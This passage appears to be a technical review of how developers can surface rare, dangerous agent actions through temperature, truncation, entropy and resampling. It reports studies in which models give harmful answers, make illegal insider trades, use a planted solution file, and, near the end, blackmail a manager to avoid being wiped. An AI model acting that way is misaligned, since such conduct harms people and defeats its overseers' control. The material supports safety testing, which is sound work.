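# Targeted perturbations versus uniform temperature for finding rare agent actions

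## Agents, sampling and rare actions

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. The model writes requests for actions, such as running a command, searching a database or sending an email, and the program executes them and returns the results to the model. Because the model draws its text at random from a probability distribution, the same agent can act differently each time it runs the same task. Most of these differences are harmless, but an agent that nearly always asks before deleting a file may, once in a very large number of runs, delete it without asking. Developers who want to see such behaviour before release can run the agent over and over, which is expensive, or disturb the model so that unusual behaviour turns up sooner. The simplest disturbance raises the randomness of every token the model writes. More selective ones add randomness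 only at certain points or alter the model's internal computation. With all of these methods, it is hard to know whether the undisturbed agent would ever do what the disturbed one did.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates further tokens, and the program converts them back into text. If the text is a message to the user, the agent stops. If it is a tool call, such as a request to run the shell command `cat README.md`, the program runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. An agent can repeat this cycle hundreds of times before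 it stops. One complete run on a task, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool results, is called a rollout.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, describes the smaller loop that runs inside each query. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software called the decoder picks one, the chosen token joins the context, and the model computes new probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. That is too many to list, so the ordinary way to learn about a model's behaviour is to sample from it.

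The probabilities come out of a stack of layers. Each token in the context enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer transforms the vectors, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. The vectors that the model computes at each layer and token position are its activations. At the top of the stack the model takes the vector at the last position, h, and compares it with a learned vector wᵢ for each candidate token i. This gives every token a raw score, or logit:

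zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a learned constant. A function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible tokens and h = (1.0, 0.5). The logits are 2.5 for `lookup_order`, 1.35 for `escalate_case`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`. Softmax gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so it would look up the order every time. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T before the softmax, so temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the agent would deny the request about once in fifty runs. Here, "base model" means the unperturbed model sampled at temperature 1, although elsewhere it often means a model before its safety training.

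### Tokens and actions

The text that a model writes is not yet an action. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) makes the separation explicit: the generated tokens may contain reasoning or formatting, and a fixed parser extracts the executable command from them. Many different texts can therefore lead to the same action. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, accordingly define an action's probability as a sum over every token sequence that reduces to it:

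π(a | h) = Σ Πₖ q(vₖ | h, v₁ … vₖ₋₁)

Here h is the history so far (not the vector h above), the sum runs over all sequences v that reduce to action a, and q is the probability of each token given the history and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of the task, the starting observation, each action and each response from the environment.

An agent's distribution over tokens can differ a lot from its distribution over actions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to begin with "Let me check" or "I'll look that up", and makes the same database query either way. Its distribution over tokens is spread out at that point, but its distribution over actions is concentrated on one query. A small difference in tokens can also produce a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one selecting customers whose status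 is "active" and the other selecting those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by only a few tokens but return different records.

A rare action is one that the base model takes with small but non-zero probability in a given situation. A one-in-a-million action can result from a single token with that probability, or from six successive choices that each had a one-in-ten chance. A method that adds randomness at one point could find the first kind of action and miss the second.

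### Why rarity matters

Suppose an agent takes some dangerous action with probability ε in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass without it is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent takes a rare action with probability ε = 10⁻⁶ per run, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the action. Over n = 1,000,000 runs, the chance of no occurrences is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 0.368, so the chance of at least one is about 63.2%. Over three million runs it is 95%. The expected number of occurrences in a million runs is nε = 1, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same figures in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and approximate the chance by nε, which works only while nε is far below one.

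An action with ε = 0.003 has about a 5% chance of never occurring in 1,000 runs, so 1,000 runs without the action are still compatible with a rate of three per thousand.

In practice, ε varies between situations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the general form for the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces it, and point out that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest pᵢ. These queries can be hard to recognise in advance. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests without any adversarial intent. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of 25 paraphrases.

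Rare events matter more for agents because one may delete a production database or make an irreversible payment. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Long rollouts also increase the risk. If tool calls are independent, an action with a probability of 10⁻⁸ at each call has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ of happening at least once in a run of 200 calls.

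### What repeated sampling turns up

Angell and colleagues measured how much testers miss by looking at a single answer. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and added no jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a refusal). Five safety-trained models answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another model, fine-tuned as a judge, scored each answer between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

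| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of models depended on the number of samples, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B changing places after about 1,000 samples per query. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stochastic CHAOS* that tests with deterministic decoding systematically understate the risk of rare but dangerous completions.

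The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of safe queries as having produced harm, by the arithmetic above. However, the judge flagged only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's queries, so its false alarm rate on that model's answers can hardly have exceeded two in 100,000, assuming the errors were spread evenly across queries. The other models' answers may have been harder to judge, but errors alone seem unlikely to have produced the jump from 1.6% to 74.0%.

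A more serious limit for research on agents is that the experiment used only single-turn chats, without tools, and models that do no extended reasoning. The experiment shows that a model whose greedy answers look safe can still have harmful text in the tail of its output distribution, but it does not measure how often an agent would reach a harmful action after fifty tool calls. Angell and colleagues sketch how their approach might extend to several turns, but they report no experiment testing this.

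### Finding an example and estimating a rate

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow from statistical physics a distinction between estimating how likely rare events are and exploring what they are like. An example of a rare action is useful even without a rate. A developer can learn from it that the action is possible, see the reasoning and tool results that came before it, and perhaps fix the cause. But the example does not show how often the action occurs. If a perturbed agent deletes the database in 5% of its rollouts, the base model might do so once in ten thousand runs or once in a trillion. Yang and colleagues likewise object that red teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that provoke failures, does not establish how often those failures occur.

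Estimating the rate of an action after finding an example takes a further step, such as importance sampling, which reweights each output by its relative probability under the base and perturbed models. Estimating such rates is hard even in very small systems. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often a random input would make a particular token the top-scoring one in transformers of one to four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each input distribution. Some of the estimators they compared often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because their searches had found no triggering input. A developer who took this zero literally would conclude that the event could not happen.

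### Where to intervene, and how to judge the result

Developers can perturb a model's output distribution, activations or weights without changing its task. Perturbing the output distribution means drawing from altered token probabilities, at every step or only at some. In the toy example, subtracting 1 from the first number in the activations h, and changing nothing else, raises the probability of `deny_request` from 1.9% to 17.5%. Angell and colleagues did something similar at scale when they added a fixed vector to their models' activations to make harmful answers more common. Yang and colleagues instead used gradient descent to adjust the weights, which are a model's learned numbers, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and reached events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Developers can also rewrite the prompt, but that changes the situation, and an action that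 is common under the new prompt may have no bearing on the old one.

Such methods can be compared on three measures. The first is the hit rate, the share of perturbed rollouts that contain a coherent action of the kind sought. The action must be coherent because enough noise will make any agent emit broken commands or delete folders that do not exist. Angell and colleagues used a similar condition in their tests for flattery and made-up facts, counting an answer only if a judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both coherence and the trait itself.

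Realism is how probable the found rollout, or the route to its action, is under the base model. A rollout's raw probability alone is a poor guide, because even twenty unremarkable tokens, each with a probability of one half, have a joint probability of about one in a million. It is fairer to compare the rollout with ordinary ones of similar length, or to consider only the choices that led to the action and ignore the wording around them. Realism tends to fall as the hit rate rises. Angell and colleagues note that stronger steering makes harmful samples more likely but can also widen the mismatch between the steered model and the original.

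Diversity is how many distinct kinds of action a method finds. Ten rollouts that delete the same folder count as one kind, even if each gives a different explanation. A high hit rate can hide low diversity. Yang and colleagues warn that optimising to make an event more frequent can also concentrate probability on a few easily discovered routes, so the developer sees the same failure repeatedly.

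## Raising the temperature at every token

Under uniform temperature, a developer picks one sampling temperature above 1 and applies it to every token of a rollout. The probability of token i, whose logit is zᵢ, becomes

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The same formula can start from pᵢ, the token's probability at temperature 1:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Temperature T therefore raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. At temperature 2, the new ratio is the square root of the old one, so a token that was a million times less likely than the most likely token becomes a thousand times less likely. In the customer-service example above, the chance of `deny_request` rises from 1.9% to 7.9%.

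That toy agent had only four tokens to choose from, but a real model may have more than 100,000, most of which make no sense at any given point. Raising the temperature raises the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a science-fiction story written by Llama-3.1-8B. At one point in the story, four tokens held 90% of the probability at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 it took 51,845 tokens to reach 90%.

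### A step of 200 tokens

A simplified example shows why this tail matters for finding rare actions. Suppose an agent writes a step of 200 tokens. At 199 of them, the right token has a probability of 0.999, and 1,000 junk tokens share the remaining 0.001. At the other token, the agent chooses between a safe tool, with probability 0.999, and a dangerous one, with probability 0.001. A single junk token ruins the step, so the agent takes a coherent dangerous action only if it picks the dangerous tool and gets the other 199 tokens right.

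At temperature 1, the chance of getting 199 right tokens is 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 82%, so the probability of a coherent dangerous step is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁴. At temperature 1.2, the dangerous tool becomes about three times as likely. But the probability of each junk token rises from one in a million to about one in 100,000, which raises the chance of junk at each position from 0.1% to about 1%. Only 14% of steps now contain no junk, and the probability of a coherent dangerous step falls to about 4.3 × 10⁻⁴.

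| Temperature | Dangerous tool at the deciding token | Other 199 tokens all clean | Coherent dangerous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 82% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.07 | 0.16% | 61% | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.2 | 0.32% | 14% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.5 | 0.99% | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 3.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁶² |

The best uniform temperature in this example is about 1.07, which raises the hit rate by only 17%. At temperature 2, the dangerous tool is about 30 times as likely as before, but almost no step is clean enough for the agent to use it.

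The result depends heavily on length. If the step had 20 tokens instead of 200, the best temperature would be about 1.3, and coherent dangerous steps would be about three times as common as at temperature 1. The assumption that any junk token ruins the step is also pessimistic. An odd word in the agent's reasoning may do no harm, and real agents could hardly finish tasks of a hundred commands if they lost 18% of their steps at temperature 1. So either a real model's tail is thinner at many positions than the one assumed here, or the agent can work despite some junk tokens.

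Still, real agents break down at similar temperatures. Roush and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix real software bugs with patches that pass the project's own tests. With no restriction on which tokens it could draw, an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B fixed 34 of 100 bugs at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. An agent built on the larger Qwen3.5-27B fixed 72% of a set of 50 bugs at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. The agents failed because they wrote commands that the program around them could not parse. At temperature 2, agents whose sampling rules allowed very unlikely tokens typically wrote three to five malformed commands in their first few turns, and the program ended their runs after three to nine steps. A developer looking for dangerous actions would learn very little from such runs.

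Models break down at different temperatures. Gemma-4-31B fixed about as many bugs at temperature 1.5 under every sampling rule that Roush and colleagues tried. They suspect that a cap on the size of Gemma's logits keeps its distribution peaked, but they did not test this separately.

### Cutting off the tail

The usual remedy for junk is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, for example 0.9. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, for example a tenth with min-p 0.1. A newer rule, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature divides the logits and their standard deviation by the same number, so it never changes which tokens top-nσ keeps.

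The order of operations also matters. Most common software for running models applies temperature before truncating, so top-p and min-p work on a distribution that temperature has already flattened. The table below shows how many of 100 bugs Qwen3.5-9B agents fixed in the experiment by Roush and colleagues. It also shows the median number of tokens each rule kept per position, which the researchers counted in long texts by ten other models.

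| Rule | Tokens kept, T = 1 | Tokens kept, T = 2 | Bugs fixed, T = 1 | Bugs fixed, T = 1.5 | Bugs fixed, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

An agent can work at temperature 2 with a tight rule. Some scores are higher than at temperature 1, partly because more of the agents at temperature 1 ran out of steps before submitting a patch. The agents stay coherent at temperature 2 because, at most positions, the rule leaves them only one token to choose from. A rule that removes nearly every unlikely token can also remove the token that begins a rare action. Roush and colleagues counted fixed bugs and malformed commands, and did not look for dangerous actions.

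In the 200-token example at temperature 2, the safe tool has a probability of about 97% at the deciding token. That alone meets top-p's 90% quota, so top-p discards the dangerous tool, which is the action the developer wants to see. At each of the other 199 positions, the right token has a probability of only about 50%, so top-p keeps about 800 junk tokens to fill the quota, and most of the nonsense remains.

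At temperature 2, min-p 0.1 removes all the junk, but it also removes the dangerous tool, which is only about 3% as likely as the safe one. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would keep the tool, still exclude the junk, and raise the probability of a coherent dangerous step to about 3%, nearly forty times its value at temperature 1. This works because the example has a wide gap in probability between the dangerous token and the junk. If the dangerous tool had a probability of one in a million, like each junk token, no threshold could separate them. Real distributions seldom have such a wide gap. When Roush and colleagues had eight models write long fiction with min-p at 0.02, which is stricter than 0.01, text quality collapsed above temperature 1.3.

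Truncation is much less of a problem for a one-in-a-million action that takes six successive one-in-ten choices, as in the earlier example. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.9 probability at each choice, min-p 0.1 always keeps the needed token, because 0.1 is more than a tenth of 0.9. At temperature 2, the needed token's probability rises to one in four at each choice, so the whole path has a probability of one in 4,096. High temperature with a tight truncation rule is therefore a reasonable way to look for actions that an agent reaches through several moderately unlikely choices, but it works poorly for actions that depend on one very unlikely token.

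Roush and colleagues also tried forcing top-nσ to keep at least two tokens at every position. This helped with fiction because it stopped the models from repeating themselves, but for coding agents at temperature 2 it raised the number of malformed commands per run from 0.06 to 9.6. A second choice is harmless in the middle of a sentence, but at many positions in a command only one token is correct, and the rule keeps at least one wrong token there too.

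### Random tokens and random actions

Even when a hotter agent stays coherent, it may only describe the same action in different words rather than vary its actions. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, tested this on a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown, noisy rewards. Their agent, built on Mixtral-8x7B, wrote a short thought and then pressed one of two buttons. In the temperature sweep, both buttons gave 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the agent had no good reason to prefer either. It still settled on one button after a few rounds.

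The researchers raised the temperature until they could no longer parse a valid action from the agent's text. Up to that point, the agent settled on one button about as readily as before. On a separate set of 100 prompts, action entropy also hardly changed with temperature. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations raised action entropy a good deal, so the model was able to choose more evenly. Late in a run, differently worded thoughts tended to end with the same button.

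This result is limited evidence about rare actions, because action entropy mostly reflects common ones. If the probability of the less popular of two buttons rises from 0.1% to 1%, the entropy rises from about 0.01 to 0.06, out of a maximum of 0.69. Rahn and colleagues also estimated entropy from 25 completions per prompt, and an action with a probability of 1% would be absent from 78% of such batches. They could therefore have missed a tenfold increase in a rare action. The experiment shows only that temperature did not change what the agent usually did.

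Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) argue in *DORA Explorer* that a higher temperature spreads out the distribution over tokens but not necessarily the distribution over actions. A sequence that an agent samples at high temperature may therefore be a new action, an old action in new words, or an invalid command.

*DORA Explorer* reports better results from raising the temperature in a bandit task than Rahn and colleagues do. An agent built on Llama-3.1-8B chose among five buttons for 500 rounds, and one button gave a reward more often than the others. At temperature 1, in 85% of runs the agent never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. At temperature 1.5, this happened in none of the 20 runs, and the agent pressed the best button 68% of the time, up from 13%. The two experiments used different models and numbers of buttons, so the reason for the disagreement is uncertain.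 Output length may have contributed, because the agent in *DORA Explorer* only had to name a button in a fixed format, whereas the agent of Rahn and colleagues first wrote out a thought, so there were more places for junk to appear.

The advantage disappeared when Gurjar and colleagues tested agents in a harder environment, TextWorld, a set of text games in which the player finds ingredients and follows recipes. The Llama agent scored 39% at temperature 0, 14% at temperature 1 and zero at 1.5. An agent built on Mistral Small 22B fell from 60% to 6% between temperatures 0 and 1. Qwen-2.5-7B was less affected and still scored 13% at temperature 2. The researchers attribute the decline to invalid and incoherent actions.

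Gurjar and colleagues' own method, DORA, applies the randomness to complete actions. When the agent decides to explore, DORA prompts the model for a list of 20 candidate actions and discards any that the agent has already tried in the same situation. Each remaining candidate gets a score, which is higher if its tokens are likely on average and lower if some are much less likely than others. DORA then draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λs), where s is the score and λ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. With DORA, the Llama agent scored 45% on TextWorld and the Mistral agent 74%. Drawing at random from the same kind of candidate list did much worse, so the scoring accounted for some of DORA's performance. However, Gurjar and colleagues designed DORA for exploring games and did not use it to look for dangerous behaviour. Asking for a list of 20 actions also changes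 the prompt, so the list may include actions that the base model would never have taken under the original prompt.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, by Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), describes an intermediate case. Language models played a game of combining elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the larger models repeated fewer old combinations, so their actions became more varied, but most of the new combinations produced nothing. Higher temperature made the models more likely to try elements they had used less, but no better at picking elements that would lead to further discoveries.

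In a more recent sweep on a realistic agent task, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a file containing the complete solution in the working directory of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b came across the file in 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37%. Varying the temperature across five values from 0 to 1 had a negligible effect on how often the agent used the file. Other changes had a large effect. For example, cutting the model's reasoning budget from high to low reduced the share of runs in which it opened or used the file from 37% to 11%.

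This is good evidence that temperatures up to 1 did not alter one decision. It has little bearing on the search for rare actions, because the sweep stopped at temperature 1 and an action that occurs in 37% of runs is not rare. The same paper includes a rarer action that would be a better candidate for a temperature sweep. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the agent saw a command described as giving the complete solution in 98% of runs and called it in 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues report no temperature sweep for that action.

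### Unsafe actions and refusals

The best evidence for raising the temperature comes from an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, in which Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) varied the temperature of agents that could make an illegal trade on inside information. Each agent received a scripted history and then made a single decision. The researchers ran each of seven models 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, without truncation. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%.

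These large effects show that randomness in tokens can become randomness in actions, but not every model followed this pattern. DeepSeek's rate fell again above 0.6, and Mistral Small 3.2, which traded illegally in most runs at every temperature, did so slightly less often as the temperature rose. For Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, the rate was indistinguishable from zero at every temperature. These three models also made no illegal trades in 27,000 further runs with altered wording at temperature 0.7. Libert and colleagues point out that the models may have robust objections to insider trading or may only have learned to recognise a published test. The 27,000 runs also cannot rule out an illegal trade that happens once in 100,000 runs.

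The sweep also stopped at temperature 1, the base model's starting temperature. Its results are a strong argument against testing an agent only at temperature 0, but they do not show that temperatures above 1 would reveal anything more.

An older result from single-turn chat has the same limit. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that changing decoding settings such as temperature was enough to make safety-trained open models give harmful answers much more often, but they only tried temperatures from 0.05 to 1. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) went above 1, again in single-turn chat, to test how well refusals hold up in seven newer models. They took prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2, using truncation to keep the text readable. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers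 were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers.

Most refusals therefore persist at a high temperature, but a developer who samples ten answers has a fair chance of finding one that isn't a refusal. That answer may not be harmful, because some of the test prompts were harmless and a model should have answered them. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, so errors had much less room to build up than in a run of a hundred commands.

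Some of the variation between runs has nothing to do with temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Joshi and colleagues explain that even greedy decoding can vary, because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order when they process other users' requests at the same time. The resulting rounding differences are tiny but can reverse a near-tie between two tokens. A developer who compares temperatures should therefore repeat each setting several times. In the insider-trading experiment, repeated batches of 300 runs at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two temperatures may be due to chance.

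### When it is enough

Uniform temperature is easy to use. It requires no access to a model's weights or activations, no training data, and no guess about where in the rollout the dangerous decision will occur. Developers can usually change it with one setting, but Pan and colleagues could not set the temperature of OpenAI's o1.

Raising the temperature at every token works best when the agent's output is short and the program around it accepts only a few actions, such as choosing a button or approving a payment. It also works for actions that an agent reaches through several mildly unlikely choices, as long as the truncation rule keeps those choices. A developer can find the usable range by raising the temperature in small steps and counting the commands that fail to parse. Once that number climbs, raising the temperature further mostly produces broken runs.

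For agents that write long steps, raising the temperature has to beat running the base model more often. In the 200-token example, the best temperature produced 17% more steps that were both coherent and dangerous than temperature 1 did. A developer could get the same number by running the unperturbed agent 17% more often, and every dangerous action found that way would be one the base model took itself.

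## Finding the steps where an action is decided

In the 200-token example, a high temperature helps only at the token where the agent picks a tool and does harm at the other 199. A developer who knew where that token was could add randomness only there. That token is an example of a deciding step, which is a token, sentence or whole turn where the probability of the final action changes sharply.

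Let qₜ be the probability that the base model will take the action, given everything in the rollout up to position t. At the start, q₀ equals ε, the action's rate per run. At the end, q is 1 if the agent took the action and 0 if it did not. In the 200-token example, ignoring junk, q stays at 0.001 until the agent names a tool, then goes to 1 or 0. If an action instead requires six successive one-in-ten choices, each choice multiplies q by ten, raising it from 10⁻⁶ to 1 overall, so all six matter equally when measured by ratio. But the first choice adds only 0.000009 to q, while the last adds 0.9. A developer who looks for large differences in q will therefore find only the last choice.

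### Token entropy

The cheapest way to guess at deciding steps is to look for places where the model is unsure of its next token. The usual measure is token entropy,

Hₜ = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and largest if all tokens are equally likely. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, which are 1.44 times larger. The model computes the probabilities anyway, so a developer who can read them gets the entropy of every position for the price of one ordinary rollout.

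Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, wrote while solving competition mathematics problems at temperature 1. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens, where the choice of token was uncertain, were typically words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", while the low-entropy ones were typically word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The researchers call the top fifth "forking tokens" because the choice made there often changes the direction of the reasoning.

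*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, by Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), gives some support to this idea. They compared base models with versions trained further on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, the two versions preferred different tokens at no more than about 4% of positions, and the base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher there than elsewhere. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the base model's entropy was above a threshold. The trained model chose only 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, yet this closed the whole accuracy gap for one pair of models and part of it for the others. High entropy therefore marked many of the positions that mattered. But the trained model's token was on average about the base model's second choice, so the result doesn't show that entropy can find positions where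 the important token is a one-in-a-thousand choice.

Many high-entropy positions don't affect which action an agent takes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, collected short phrases that recur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and counted the tokens inside them as planning tokens. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest mostly reflected variation in wording or calculation. For agents, this result probably overstates the share of high-entropy tokens that don't matter, because a tool's name would never count as a planning phrase, however much depended on it.

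Synonyms are the clearest case of harmless uncertainty. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives the example of a position where entropy is high because the next word could be "company" or "company's", but the answer is the same either way.

The evidence from agents is mixed. In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the highest-entropy tokens in tool-using agents' rollouts were spread throughout the reasoning rather than concentrated at tool calls. When they restarted the agent from various tokens, higher entropy did not consistently mean a less certain outcome. Some of the high-entropy tokens were just rare nouns, such as the names of months. Entropy was a better guide to decisions at the scale of whole turns in *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026). Of the turns at which the agent made a critical decision, such as switching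 from scanning the material to checking a finding, 79.2% had above-average entropy. Searching only the turns with above-average entropy would therefore have missed about a fifth of these decisions.

High-entropy tokens also tend to cluster, so several of the top few may come from the same sentence. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) tested this by restarting a model's reasoning at four high-entropy tokens. Forcing them to be at least a tenth of the text apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3. Measuring entropy over whole sentences worked better still, which suggests that clustering was only part of the problem.

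### Why a rare choice looks like a certain one

These false alarms waste effort, but a developer can discard them later. A bigger problem for rare actions is that the deciding step can have almost no entropy. A token with probability p adds −p log p to the entropy, a term that shrinks nearly as fast as p.

| Choice at one position | Probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
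| Safe or dangerous tool | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Safe or very rarely used dangerous tool | 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| Ordinary position in the 200-token example | 0.999, and 1,000 junk tokens sharing 0.001 | 0.021 |

The choice of tool has about a ninetieth of the entropy of the choice between synonyms. In natural logarithms, the usual convention in this field, its entropy is 0.008, which would put it in the lower half of the tokens that Wang, Yu and colleagues measured. In the 200-token example, the other 199 positions each have about twice its entropy, because they spread the same 0.001 of probability over a thousand junk tokens instead of one dangerous tool. A developer who tried the highest-entropy positions first would therefore reach the deciding step last.

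Many programs that run models return only the most likely tokens and their probabilities. *TreeAdv* (2026) computes entropy from the top 20 tokens and treats all others as having zero probability. This helps in the 200-token example because it discards most of the junk and ranks the choice of tool first. But if the dangerous tool ranked below twentieth, the calculation would leave it out. *TreeAdv* also ignores a list of tokens, such as brackets and spaces, where high entropy usually reflects formatting.

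*Fork-Think with Confidence*, by Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), uses a similar shortcut. A model writes up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding, and the method finds the position where the model's confidence, measured from its ten most likely tokens, is lowest. It then samples 32 continuations from that position. On mathematics and science questions, this used up to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 full answers, usually with similar accuracy. Greedy decoding suits that purpose, but it always takes the most likely token, so its path is a poor place to look for a rare action.

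### Cutting the rollout and continuing it

Resampling estimates q directly. A developer cuts a rollout at some position, has the model continue from there many times, and uses the fraction of continuations that end in the action as the estimate. Repeating this at other positions gives a curve, which jumps at the deciding steps. Swapping one synonym for another doesn't produce a jump, because it doesn't change q.

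Rahn and colleagues did this after every token of their two-button agent's replies, sampling 20 continuations each time. They show two rounds from one run. In the fourth round, the probability of pressing the first button shifted gradually as the agent wrote its thought, so individual tokens were settling the choice. By the seventeenth round, the thought no longer changed that probability, so adding randomness to it would have changed only the explanation.

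Twenty continuations give a rough estimate. If none of them contains the action, its probability could still be as high as 14%. The number of tokens generated also grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more places to cut and more left to write after each cut. Resampling a 200-token step 20 times at every token takes 4,000 continuations averaging 100 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens. A 20,000-token rollout would take about four billion, and its tools would also have to be run. Researchers therefore usually cut between sentences or turns.

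### A blackmail scenario, sentence by sentence

*Thought Branches*, by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), is the most relevant example for dangerous actions. It uses a well-known test scenario in which an AI system that handles a company's email learns from the inbox that a manager is about to wipe the system and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

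To measure the importance of a sentence, they cut the trace just before it and let the model write something else. They kept the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their outcomes with those of continuations that kept the original sentence:

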